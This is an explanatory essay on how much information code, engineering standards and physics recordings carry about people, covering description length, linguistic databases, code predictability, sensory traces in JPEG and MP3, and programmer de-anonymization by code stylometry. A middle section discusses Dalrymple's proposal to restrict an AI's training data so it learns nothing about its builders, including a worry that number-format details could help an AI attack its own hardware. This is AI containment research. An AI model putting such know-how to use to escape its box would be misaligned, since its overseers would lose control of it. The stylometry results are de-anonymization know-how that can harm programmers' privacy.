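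A list that leaves nothing out can have a very short description, but its entry numbers are long. Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" describes a library of every possible book of a certain length. A one-line program could print such a library. But if each book has 600,000 characters from an alphabet of 32, each character takes 5 bits, so picking out one book takes 3 million bits. An ordinary English book of that length can be compressed to about 600,000 bits, so picking it out of this library takes five times as many bits as writing it down.

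Description length also offers a way to apply mutual information to a single humanity. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines a version for individual objects that needs no probabilities:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

If x is a body of technical data and y is a full account of humanity, this is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. The number depends slightly on the programming language, and no program can calculate K for every input.

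### These laws, at this address

Physics may offer a list that is short to describe but more selective than Borges's library. If the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe both take few bits to write out, a short program could generate every history they allow. Specifying humanity would then require only that program and an address, which is the extra information needed to pick out the history that contains people and locate them in it.

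In *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, Tegmark (1996) argued that the first part could be very short. He assumes that shortly after the Big Bang the universe had a simple, symmetrical wave function, the mathematical description of a quantum system. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, matter could not have been spread perfectly evenly, so this wave function already combined many slightly different arrangements. Gravity amplified the differences until they affected where planets formed. If the wave function never collapses to a single outcome, it contains all these arrangements as separate branches, with Earth in one place in one branch and a metre further north in another. A program can compute all the branches together from only the initial state and the equation of motion, so together they have a tiny description length. But people see only one branch, and a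 single branch takes an enormous number of bits to describe.

Tegmark illustrates this with an experimenter who measures n silver atoms, each with an even chance of coming out "up" or "down". A short program describes the combined state, which contains every possible sequence of results. In almost every branch, though, the experimenter has recorded a random-looking sequence that takes about n bits to describe. This is because there are 2ⁿ sequences but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence, so fewer than one sequence in 1,000 can have a description that short. *Law without law* (2017) restates Tegmark's argument in these terms. Tegmark has also made the same point about whole numbers, since a short program can list them all but an arbitrary number m takes about log₂ m bits to specify. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) criticizes the argument in which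 he makes this point.

So the bits that seem to disappear from the universe as a whole reappear in the address. The part of the address that matters most here consists of what the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, in an essay published by the National Academies, calls "frozen accidents", chance events whose outcomes produce a great deal of regularity afterwards. In an example quoted by Farnam Street, Henry VIII became king of England because his older brother Arthur died, and that death led to all the coins and charters that bear Henry's name and to the way the Church of England separated from Rome. Gell-Mann also writes, in Edge's *Plectics*, that even exact knowledge of the fundamental law and the initial condition would not determine the history of the universe.

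Frozen accidents make the address shorter than a list of everything they affected. If Arthur had one chance in four of dying before he could inherit, his death adds 2 bits to the address, and Henry's name on each coin then adds almost nothing. This doesn't reduce the description length of humanity, because the shortest program would already use any such regularity. The laws and the address form one program for printing the facts about humanity, with some extra bits for a rule to identify languages and institutions from the positions of particles. That program may be the shortest one or much longer.

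The address would certainly be too long if it had to specify a single branch, because it would then record the path of every air molecule. Ćirković's *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a 2001 reply to Tegmark, points out that any set of observations fits a family of close branches. The address could therefore specify only the family in which the facts of interest hold. Gell-Mann and Lloyd similarly leave out features that count as random or incidental when they define a thing's effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities. Picking out a family takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the total probability that physics gives to its branches, but nobody has calculated p for humanity.

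There are still reasons to expect a long address. The laws of physics alone don't settle any contingent fact about humanity. Some of these facts might follow from a few early accidents and so take few extra bits to specify. Others, such as which of many equally good sequences ended up in a stretch of the genome, or which sounds came to mean "water", probably had to be settled one by one. The 80 bits that pick out the Sun don't show otherwise, because they refer to a star map of one particular branch, and the laws don't determine which branch.

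Tegmark's conclusion also depends on disputed physics. Tegmark concedes that the argument fails if the wave function collapses at random, because each measurement of an atom would then add a bit to the state of the universe. Ćirković objects that the argument works only if the branches stay completely isolated from one another, and that only the information within a single branch matters to physics. This dispute makes little difference to a reasoner trying to learn about humanity, because the accidents need about the same number of bits whether they are part of the universe's state or of an address within it.

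Only an ideal inferrer could make full use of a short address, as with the short description in the genome. A reasoner that knew the laws would still need a source for the address. Technical data would supply part of it, because they rule out every history in which nobody produced them.

### How much a good list saves: the case of grammar

Linguists have compiled the kind of list that a reasoner with only technical data would lack. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) introduced Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,467 languages and dialects. Much of the paper's analysis uses 1,509 languages and 113 yes-or-no features, such as whether a language puts its verbs last. These features allow 2¹¹³ combinations of answers, more than 10³⁴, so a reasoner that considered all of them equally likely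 would need 113 bits to identify one. A reasoner with the list of 1,509 languages and their answers would need fewer than 11 bits to pick out a language, and usually no other language on the list would have the same set of answers.

A reasoner who knew general tendencies but didn't have the list would fall somewhere in between. For example, many features have a common answer and a rare one. Two languages in the sample differ on 39 of the 113 features on average, whereas two rows of coin tosses would differ on about 56. If all the features were equally lopsided, an average of 39 would mean that about 78% of languages gave the more common answer to each. An answer with those odds carries 0.76 bits, which reduces the total from 113 bits to 86. The true figure could be a few bits higher because of gaps in the data, but it would be lower if some features are more lopsided than others.

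Correlations between features further reduce the information needed to pick out a fact. Graff, Chousou-Polydouri and colleagues (2025), in *Curating global datasets of structural linguistic features for independence*, counted how often two kinds of word order occur together. The first is whether a language has prepositions, which come before the noun like "in" in English, or postpositions, which come after it. The second is whether a possessor comes before the thing possessed, as in "Mary's house", or after it.

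| | Possessor after the noun | Possessor before the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 344 languages | 53 languages |
| Postpositions | 13 languages | 434 languages |

Taken separately, the two features carry 1.00 and 0.98 bits. The entropy of the four combinations is 1.36 bits, so the correlation reduces the total by 0.62 bits. A reasoner who knows that a language has postpositions can be almost certain of the possessor's position.

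Prediction tests confirm that such correlations are useful. In the *SIGTYP 2020 Shared Task* (2020), teams built systems to fill in missing features of languages from six groups around the world. The training data excluded each group's close relatives and all languages spoken within 1,000 kilometres of it. The best system was right 71% to 80% of the time, depending on the group, while always guessing the most common answer was right 37% to 58% of the time. But even the strongest systems did poorly when given few features of a language. Skirgård and colleagues filled the gaps in their own table with an estimated error rate of 14%. At that rate, a yes-or-no feature adds at most about 0.58 bits on average once nearly all the others are known.

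However, the correlations don't reduce grammar to a handful of choices. Skirgård and colleagues found that the best number of main dimensions for describing how grammars vary was 19, and these explained only 49% of the variation. They also scored how unusual each language is by its surprisal, which depends on the logarithm of its estimated probability. These scores rank languages by the information needed to identify them, but don't give totals in bits. Languages with no known relatives make up 4% of the database but 19% of the most unusual languages, so a reasoner that relied on the general tendencies would need more information to identify them than to identify most other languages.

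Many of the correlations may themselves be frozen accidents. If an ancestral language combined two features by chance and its descendants kept both, the features will appear together in hundreds of languages even if neither makes the other more likely. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, used Grambank to test 191 proposed rules of the form "if a language has X, it has Y". A simple analysis supported 174 of them, but only 60 were still supported when the researchers accounted for common descent and geography and tested whether the paired features had evolved together.

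The other correlations can still save bits for a reasoner that has data on the world's languages, but one that has never seen a language could not derive them from general principles. It might have some chance of deriving the 60, which Verkerk and colleagues think may reflect common pressures on thought and communication. Languages in the Americas provide some independent evidence that such pressures exist. They have developed from a small number of founding lineages over the past 15,000 to 30,000 years, yet Skirgård and colleagues found that their grammars do not form a cluster separate from those of the rest of the world.

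Even the figure of 113 bits holds only if the reasoner already has the questions. Writing them out takes about 8,000 bits, at roughly 70 characters a question and 1 bit a character, for a reader who already knows English and what a noun is. A reasoner that had seen only technical data would have to come up with the questions itself and estimate how often the answer to each is yes across human languages.

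## What do code, physics and engineering data carry about people?

People leave traces in technical data when programmers choose names, engineers design equipment for human eyes and ears, organizations divide up work, and sensitive instruments pick up nearby human activity. Researchers have measured many of these traces, usually to predict code or remove interference. Their results rarely give the mutual information between the data and a contingent fact about humanity, but they often set an upper limit on it or show that it is above zero.

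### Names and comments in code

Replacing every variable name with an arbitrary string and deleting the comments would not change how most programs run. Programmers write names and comments mainly for other people, so these are the obvious place to look for facts about humanity.

Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, measured how much of a program's text programmers are free to invent. They divided code into tokens, such as names, numbers and brackets. Some tokens, such as "if" and the semicolon, belong to a fixed set defined by the programming language. Names, data types and literal values (numbers and quoted text) are outside that set, and they made up 38.5% of the tokens in Java and 56.5% in Haskell. The comparable share in English, which excludes punctuation and function words like "the", was 53.1%.

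These figures ignore comments. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) assembled 787,562 functions (self-contained pieces of a program), each with a docstring that describes in ordinary language what the function does. Python functions averaged 87 tokens and their docstrings 26. C functions averaged 82 tokens and their docstrings 39. The dataset excludes functions without docstrings, and C functions with docstrings shorter than about 25 tokens, so code in general has less description than this.

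An inferrer that knew no English could learn some of its grammar from the names in code. Casalnuovo and colleagues quote a Java fragment that includes the types FileInputStream and ByteArrayOutputStream. Java's standard library declares the first to be a kind of InputStream and the second to be a kind of OutputStream. In each name, the general term comes after the words that narrow it down. Many declarations follow this pattern, so an inferrer that took capital letters to mark the start of words could conclude that the programmers' language puts modifiers before nouns.

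The same fragment contains the number 8192, which is 2¹³. This is a round number in binary, but the programmer wrote it in decimal. A reasoner that saw many such numbers would have good evidence that programmers count in tens and use machines that work in binary.

Meanings are much harder to recover. Casalnuovo and colleagues give registeredStudent as an example of a name a programmer might invent. An inferrer could learn from the surrounding code that each registered student has a number and a list of courses. But a spare part in a warehouse also has a number and a list of things it goes with, and the code might treat the two the same way. An inferrer may therefore learn little from names about word meanings, which make up most of Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for English.

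### How predictable is code?

If people can easily predict the next token in a program, that token carries little new information about anything. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured this with a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the few before it. They trained the model on 90% of a body of text and tested it on the other 10%. Its score is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode a token using the model's predictions:

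H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For English, the cross-entropy was about 10 bits when the model used only the frequency of each word, and just under 8 bits when it also used the preceding words. For ten Java projects it was far lower, in some cases below 2 bits. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the usual gap between Java and English at 3 to 4 bits per token. Each bit doubles the predictability, so Java is 8 to 16 times as predictable as English.

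Modern language models predict code very well. Nardone and Ferragina (2026) tested 30 of them on six programming languages in *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking*. For most models, the top guess for the next token was right about 70% to 80% of the time. The test files came from the training corpus of StarCoder2, one of the best performers, which probably helped that model.

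The low cross-entropy limits how much information more code can add. The ten Java projects that Hindle and colleagues studied contain about 15 million tokens. At 2 bits per token, they would hold about 30 million bits for a reader who already knew the habits of Java programmers. This is more than twice Mollica and Piantadosi's figure for an adult's knowledge of English. But the amount of information about people must be far smaller, because most of those bits concern matters such as how to index documents.

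#### Grammar or habit?

The habits that make code predictable may be facts about people. If every programmer names a loop's counter "i", the name carries almost no information after the first few programs, but programmers could have settled on a different name. The rules of Java's grammar are also human choices, but a small committee made each of them once. Measuring how much someone could learn from code about programmers in general therefore requires separating the repetition that the grammar forces from the repetition that programmers choose.

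Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. The model's cross-entropy was always lower on code from the project it had trained on. Since all ten projects use the same grammar, each must have regularities of its own, such as a vocabulary and a usual way of doing things. Hindle and colleagues also studied 593 packages for the Ubuntu operating system and found similar regularities within types of software, such as web programs. Individual programmers also have habits, often distinctive enough to identify them.

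Casalnuovo and colleagues tried to remove the grammar by deleting keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and function words and punctuation from English. They then compared what was left. The table shows how much more predictable each programming language was than English, in bits per token, measured as the difference in medians under their simplest model.

| Language | Names, types and literals as a share of tokens | Gap from English, all tokens | Gap from English, grammar removed |
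|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 38.5% | 3.0 bits | 5.5 bits |
| C | 41.2% | 2.6 bits | 4.7 bits |
| Clojure | 50.1% | 2.1 bits | 4.1 bits |
| Ruby | 52.3% | 2.3 bits | 6.2 bits |
| Haskell | 56.5% | 2.0 bits | 5.8 bits |

The gap widened in every language, so punctuation and keywords can't fully explain why code is predictable. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that programmers repeat themselves on purpose, because code is hard to read and write and mistakes can have serious consequences. In support, they found that laws, recipes and essays by learners of English are more predictable than general English but less predictable than Java. They acknowledge that this is consistent with their theory but doesn't prove it.

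In another of their experiments, however, grammar seemed to explain about three quarters of the gap between Java and English. The gap shrank from about 3.4 bits to 0.9 when they gave a neural network the full grammatical structure of each text. Three quarters may be an overestimate, because it includes the effect of programmers' choices about which structures to use.

Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, found a much smaller difference. Without its syntax tokens, code was only slightly more repetitive than English and about as repetitive as English technical discussions on Stack Overflow. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Casalnuovo and colleagues also removed the function words from English, which makes the remaining words harder to predict and so widens the gap. Both groups found that code stays repetitive without its syntax.

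All these measurements miss some of the information that matters most here. Such a model scores a name it has never seen as "some new word", without counting the bits needed to spell it. Casalnuovo and colleagues also treat a quoted string as one token, even if it is a whole English sentence that the program displays to its users. New names and messages are rare, but they contain a lot of ordinary language.

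Training on code written by AI may not remove all of these traces, because AI models learn from human writing and follow human descriptions, so their code carries information about people indirectly. Improta and colleagues had AI models write their own version of each function from its docstring. The results were about half as long as the human versions and more uniform in style, but their vocabulary was only 12% to 15% smaller on average, and their function names in Java were longer (17 characters compared with 14). AI-written code could even include facts that the models picked up from ordinary text and that human programmers would never have put in a program.

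### Standards for human eyes and ears

Some engineering standards contain measurements of the human senses. A colour image normally stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, because most people have three types of colour-sensitive cell in the retina. Standards also specify how to combine these numbers into a single brightness. In sRGB, the usual colour space for computer screens, the formula for light intensities is

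Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

so green counts almost ten times as much as blue. The weights depend on the exact colours that a screen produces and on how sensitive the human eye is to each. A species with different eyes would need different weights for the same screen.

The JPEG image format, from 1992, contains more detail about human sight. An encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. In the standard's example table for brightness, the numbers range from 10 for a coarse pattern to 121 for a fine one. A strength of 50 becomes 5 when divided by 10, but rounds to 0 when divided by 121, so the fine pattern disappears. The committee took these numbers from experiments on what viewers could notice. In the example table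 for colour, the numbers reach 99 at much coarser patterns, because people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness.

The JPEG standard's two example quantization tables each have 64 one-byte entries, so together they carry at most 1,024 bits about human sight. Encoders may use other tables, and each file normally includes the ones it needs. A billion JPEG files might therefore repeat much the same facts about sight.

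The MP3 audio format similarly carries information about human hearing. It divides sound into 576 narrow slices of frequency and groups these into bands, each with its own precision setting. At the sampling rate of a compact disc, the lowest bands are about 150 hertz wide and one near the top is about 2,900 hertz wide. The human ear also distinguishes frequencies less finely at high pitches. MP3 encoders also use a psychoacoustic model, a set of rules that predict which sounds a listener will miss because a louder sound hides them. An inferrer with an encoder's source code would have all of these rules.

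The inferrer would first have to realize that an audio encoder's rules describe a listener. Wide bands at high frequencies might instead reflect the kinds of sound people record, and the encoder's source code may not explain why those bands are wide. Even a complete account of sight and hearing would reveal little about what people want or believe.

### The structure of organizations

The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. In one of his examples, an organization assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

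Researchers now call a version of this claim the mirroring hypothesis. Alan MacCormack and colleagues tested it in 2012 by pairing programs that did the same job, one written by a company and the other by a looser community of open-source developers. They traced which files depended on which others and calculated how much of each program a change to one file could affect. In every pair, the open-source program was more modular, meaning that changes spread less far. Some of the differences were several-fold.

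An inferrer could use this pattern to guess that a modular program came from a loose group. It wouldn't matter whether the organization shaped the code or the reverse, since mutual information is symmetric. But learning whether a company or a loose community wrote a program provides at most one bit, and the inferrer would already have to know about both kinds of organization. The correlation also has exceptions. When Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 142 studies in 2016, studies of firms mostly supported the hypothesis, but open collaborative projects often departed from it.

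### Human activity in physics data

Physicists try to keep traces of people out of their measurements but don't always succeed. For years, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia picked up perytons, bursts of about a quarter of a second whose frequency sweeps much like that of a pulse that has crossed interstellar gas. They resembled the first known fast radio burst, a type of signal that appears to come from other galaxies, closely enough to cast doubt on whether that burst was real.

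The timing gave the first clue. Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) note in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* that the 25 published perytons all occurred in office hours, mostly on weekdays. *Perytons and their Possible Sources* (2014), written before anyone knew the cause, lists one exception, which occurred at night at another observatory. It still concludes that the signals were either man-made or a local natural phenomenon.

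A signal that is equally likely at any hour has one chance in three of arriving between nine and five. If perytons occurred only in those hours, each one would favour that timing over uniform timing by a factor of three, or 1.6 bits, and twenty-five independent perytons would supply 40 bits. However, perytons tended to come in bunches, and signals from the same few minutes count as little more than one observation. Of the 46 perytons that Petroff and colleagues eventually collected, 16 came within seven minutes on a single day in 1998.

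In January 2015, new monitoring equipment showed that three perytons coincided with emissions at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, a range that microwave ovens use. Petroff and colleagues then ran the site's ovens with a mug of water inside. Letting the ovens finish their cycle produced at most one peryton, which may have come from an oven someone else was using. Opening a kitchen oven's door mid-cycle produced three bright perytons, each at the moment the door opened. This worked about half the time. Opening the door did not explain the 1998 bunch, in which many signals were 22 seconds apart. That interval matches how often the oven cycles its power at lower settings, but Petroff and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with the door closed.

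The steepness of the sweep also separated the perytons into two groups, which matched ovens in different places. All five weekend perytons belonged to the group that did not come from the staff kitchen. With more than these five, an inferrer could have noticed that a source near the telescope produced no perytons on two days in every seven. No astronomical cycle would explain that, so the pattern would be evidence of a working week. Inferring that people were heating their lunch would take far more information. Petroff and colleagues already knew about offices and microwave ovens, and they could test their guesses.

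#### Trains and lockdowns

*The Influence of Train Leakage Currents on the LEP Dipole Field* (Bravin, Brun and colleagues, 1997) describes a similar case at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. LEP was a 27-kilometre ring in which magnets steered beams of electrons and positrons. To measure the mass of a particle called the Z boson, physicists needed to know the beam energy to within about 1 million electronvolts. They already allowed for tides in the Earth's crust, rainfall and the level of Lake Geneva. But the magnetic field also fluctuated in a daily pattern, with a quiet period from midnight to 04:30.

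The cause was electric trains. Up to a quarter of the current that should have returned along the rails leaked into the ground, and some of it flowed along the metal pipe that contained the beams. On 13 November 1995, the voltage on the rails, the voltage on the pipe and the magnetic field all peaked together as the 16:50 express left Geneva for Paris. Over a typical ten-hour run, the trains raised the beam energy by a few million electronvolts. The magnet readings therefore reflected part of the railway timetable and gave evidence of when people in the area slept. Unlike the perytons, they showed no difference between weekdays and weekends, because the quiet period was the same every day.

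Seismometers record human activity over much larger areas. Thomas Lecocq and colleagues found that high-frequency ground vibrations fell by up to half during the lockdowns of 2020, with significant falls at 185 of the 268 stations they examined around the world. An inferrer with these records could tell that something had disrupted activity across many countries within a few weeks. The records would not show that the cause was a virus, or that governments had told people to stay at home.

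Finished results in physics contain much less information about people than raw recordings do. Bravin and colleagues studied the trains so that physicists could correct for them, and a well-corrected mass for the Z boson should hardly depend on the timetable. But a table of constants in metres and seconds still carries a little information about the history of measurement. Light travels at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, an awkward number because French scientists in the 1790s based the metre on the size of the Earth, while the second comes from dividing the day into 86,400 parts.

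### When would data carry nothing?

David Dalrymple (davidad) has proposed a condition under which training data would carry no information about people. In *Side-channels* (2022), he suggests using only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where organosilicon octopus minds had built the AI and atoms obeyed the now-obsolete Bohr model. He combines this with precautions against leaks through the hardware, so that a program that correctly computes a fixed mathematical function can learn about the outside world only from its inputs.

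Bayes' rule shows why the condition works. Let h and h′ be two hypotheses about who built the AI and what physics they live under, and let D be the data. The condition requires that

P(D | h) = P(D | h′)

The data then leave the odds between h and h′ unchanged. If this holds for every pair of hypotheses and every possible set of data, the mutual information between the data and the builders is zero, and even an ideal inferrer learns nothing about them. Data that were equally likely from humans and octopuses but less likely from a third species would still narrow down the possibilities.

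Dalrymple's best example is a system that learns the game of Go by playing against itself. It starts with the rules and generates all its own games, so

I(builders; games) ≤ I(builders; rules)

A billion games of Go generated from the rules alone can't carry more information about people than the rules do. The rules carry a little, because another species might have preferred a different game or board size. But a short program can state them, perhaps in a few thousand bits, and it is hard to see how so few bits would reveal much about human psychology.

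Go is of little use to engineers. Dalrymple's more practical suggestion is data from a simulator of Newtonian physics with fairly rigid, randomly shaped objects, though he thinks this would be riskier. The human traces in code, image formats and telescope recordings would all fail his test. For example, most octopuses seem to have only one type of light-sensitive pigment, so octopus engineers would have little reason to store three colours per pixel.

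#### A few bits from each number

One commenter under Dalrymple's post objected that even the format of the numbers leaks information. Computers usually store fractional numbers in a standard form with 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits. The designers also had to decide how to represent infinity, whether to have a negative zero, and how to handle subnormals, which are numbers extremely close to zero. The commenter estimated that most of these decisions reveal a few bits of information each. Rounding errors can also show how a computer divided a long sum among its processors.

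A reply argued that most of the choices are natural. Early computers such as ENIAC used decimal numbers, but manufacturers everywhere moved to binary, which suggests that other civilizations would too. The reply guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would have subnormals. If so, finding them provides at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. The reply also recommended filtering out some details that vary between manufacturers.

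Both sides could be right about the numbers. Seven choices worth 3 bits each would supply about 20 bits, enough to pick out one computer design from a million. The commenter worried that this might help an AI attack the machine it runs on, and pointed out that nobody knows how many bits such an attack would need. The leak is less serious for learning about people, because an inferrer learns about human minds only to the extent that species with different minds tend to choose different number formats.

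#### Useful work fails the test

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical problem in reply to someone who thought technology was a fairly safe subject for an AI to study. He argued that human technology does not satisfy Dalrymple's condition. The chemical industry would look different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, for instance, and so would the clothing industry if people lived under water. An AI designing faster processors would need to know how present factories work and which tools are available, and would need code samples and an English description of what the processor should do. Byrnes thought that at most a few extremely narrow parts of the job would be the same in the alternative universe. The other person conceded that this might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments on how much a restricted system could do.

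Dalrymple calls the condition a real trade-off, and says that AI developers would have to be far more careful about their data than they are by default. His condition is stricter than necessary for hiding facts about humanity alone. He also wants to keep an AI from learning virology and biochemistry, which is why he changes the laws of physics along with the builders. To hide only contingent facts about humanity, it would be enough for the data to be equally likely from any builders under the same physics. The data could then include the masses of particles and the strength of steel, provided that the units and numerals revealed nothing about the builders. Drawings for a footbridge would still fail this weaker condition, because the path's width and the handrail's height depend on the size of its users.

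## How well can programmers be identified from their code?

Code stylometry means identifying who wrote a program from the style of its code. It provides some of the most direct measurements of what technical data reveal about people. In tests on contest entries, classifiers have picked the right author from thousands of candidates more than 90% of the time, but on one large collection of students' coursework, a classifier did no better than chance. Researchers first trained each classifier on other programs whose authors they knew.

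### Turning style into numbers

Suppose an investigator has several programs by each of 100 people, and one anonymous program that one of them wrote. The investigator first has to describe every program by a list of measurements, called features. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) used three kinds. Layout features include the share of blank space and whether lines begin with tabs or spaces. Lexical features count words and symbols, such as "while". Syntactic features come from the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts nest inside one another. An "if", for example, sits above the condition it tests and the command that follows. The most useful features counted how often one kind of element sat directly above another. Renaming variables or changing the indentation does not change these counts.

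Caliskan-Islam and colleagues extracted about 120,000 features from the code of 250 programmers. They kept only those with a positive information gain, which is the mutual information between a feature and the programmer's identity. This left 928 features, of which 44% were syntactic, 1% concerned layout and the rest were lexical.

The classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree checks a series of a program's features and picks an author, and the forest chooses the author picked by the most trees. The researchers built the trees from programs with known authors and tested them on programs they had not used to build them.

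### The contest results

Most of the evidence comes from Google Code Jam, a former annual contest in which everyone solved the same problems. Comparing solutions to the same problem prevents a classifier from telling people apart by what their programs do. In the main test by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 250 contestants had each solved the same nine problems. The classifier learned from eight solutions by each person and correctly attributed the ninth in 95% of cases. Accuracy rose to 98% when the files came from a mixture of problems, probably because the programs' tasks then gave extra clues. With 1,600 contestants and nine files each, averaging about 70 lines, accuracy was about 93%.

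The structure of code identified programmers better than names or spacing did. In a group of 62 contestants, syntactic features alone gave 97% accuracy, while all the other features together gave 88%. Style also remained recognizable after two years. A classifier trained on 25 people's entries from 2012 correctly attributed 96% of their entries from 2014.

Compilation removes comments and many names. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015; final version 2018) tested whether any style remains. The researchers used a decompiler, a tool that rebuilds approximate source code from machine instructions, and reduced 705,000 features to 53. With eight labelled programs per person, their classifier identified 96% of programs by 100 contestants and 83% of programs by 600. With one labelled program per person, it still identified 65% of those by 100. The decompiled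 code had an average similarity to the original of only 0.35, where 1 means identical, but when a second model used the decompiled code to predict the original's features, its predictions scored 0.81. Compilation had changed the form of the stylistic information but preserved most of it. The test assumed that the investigator knew which compiler and settings the programmer had used.

In *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification* (2018), Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network that learned features from word frequencies. It correctly identified who wrote 92.3% of files by 8,903 C++ programmers, with seven files from each. After training on 224 people's C++ programs, it matched 90% of their C programs to the right person, though the two languages are closely related. *Language and Obfuscation Oblivious Source Code Authorship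 Attribution* later reported 84.94% accuracy across 20,458 contestants.

### Ordinary code and newer models

Contestants are experienced, work alone and mostly write their code from scratch. Experience by itself makes programmers easier to identify. On seven easy problems, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues identified 96% of programs by contestants who went on to solve 14 problems, compared with 91% for contestants who solved only those seven.

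Results are more mixed on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Caliskan and colleagues correctly attributed 65% of compiled files by 50 programmers, and Abuhamad and colleagues correctly attributed 94% of source files by 745 programmers. Both studies used projects with a single contributor. Such projects differ in subject and may include copied code, so a classifier can succeed partly by recognizing the project.

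Several people may edit the same file in a shared project, so one programmer's contribution may be only a few short fragments. Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017), in *Git Blame Who?*, studied short fragments, most of which would not compile on their own, from 106 programmers. They attributed single fragments correctly about 73% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they averaged the results over a large set of fragments known to come from one account. Combining weak evidence from many fragments can therefore identify their author.

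General-purpose language models can now help identify programmers from their code without special training. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of contest programs and asked whether the same person had written both. Each model's best accuracy was about 89%. The older GPT-3.5 scored 54%, barely better than chance, so models released since 2024 may well do better.

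Choi and colleagues also tried to identify 500 GitHub programmers from one labelled C++ file each. The models could not process 500 files at once, so the researchers ran a tournament. In each round, a model compared the anonymous file with up to 12 candidates at a time and chose the most similar, which went on to the next round. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the true author survived the first round 92% of the time, the second 79% and the last 65%.

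Yemets and Horváth (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*. They trained CodeBERT, a smaller language model specialized in code, to recognize authors. It correctly attributed 70.7% of programs by the 1,000 most active contestants in one collection, but 11.3% of programs by 1,000 contestants in another collection with only ten solutions per person. On set assignments by 690 university students, its accuracy was 0.2%, compared with 0.14% for random guessing. It also failed on more open-ended projects by 812 students.

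The students had submitted only about three programs each, which explains part of the failure. But extra files helped surprisingly little. In related tests, raising the number of files per student from 5 to 15 increased the best accuracy from 4.3% to 7.8%. For contestants, going from 5 files to 13 increased it from 53.5% to 93.7%. Yemets and Horváth suggest that students are harder to identify because they share templates, copy from one another and have not yet settled into a style. Students in some courses were easier to identify, and a classifier named the right author for 37% of programs by 500 Python students.

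### From accuracy to bits

Correctly naming one of 1,600 equally likely authors supplies log₂ 1,600, or about 10.6 bits. A classifier that makes mistakes supplies fewer. If it is right 92.83% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 1,599 names, uncertainty about whether a given answer is right subtracts 0.37 bits. In the 7.17% of cases where it is wrong, finding the true author would take another 10.6 bits, which subtracts a further 0.76 bits when averaged over all answers. That leaves 9.5 bits. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, no other pattern of mistakes at this rate would leave fewer.

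The table applies the same calculation to the main tests, treating all candidates as equally likely.

| Test | Candidates | Accuracy | Bits if always right | Bits guaranteed by the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest source code, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 1,600 | 92.8% | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| Compiled contest programs, Caliskan and colleagues | 600 | 83% | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Contest source code, Abuhamad and colleagues | 8,903 | 92.3% | 13.1 | 11.7 |
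| GitHub code with one labelled file each, Choi and colleagues | 500 | 65% | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| The most active contestants, Yemets and Horváth | 1,000 | 70.7% | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Students' set assignments, Yemets and Horváth | 690 | 0.2% | 9.4 | About 0 |

The test with 20,458 contestants guarantees about 11.6 bits of information, slightly fewer than the test with 8,903, because its lower accuracy outweighed its longer list of candidates.

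The last column is a lower bound on the information the code contains about its author. An ideal inferrer might extract more, even from the students' assignments, where CodeBERT extracted almost none. The second-to-last column is the most any inferrer could extract, because the only question was which candidate wrote the program. Identifying one living person takes 33 bits. When a classifier names one of 1,600 contestants, about 22 of those bits come from the list of candidates and fewer than 11 from the code.

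### Disguises and missing authors

An obfuscator makes code hard to read without changing what it does. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested how well they could identify a program's author from among 20 programmers after applying one of two obfuscators. The first, Stunnix, scrambled names and removed comments and spaces, and accuracy stayed at about 99%. The second, Tigress, rebuilt each function as an interpreter with its own instruction set. This reduced accuracy from 96% to 67%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing, and made the programs nine times slower.

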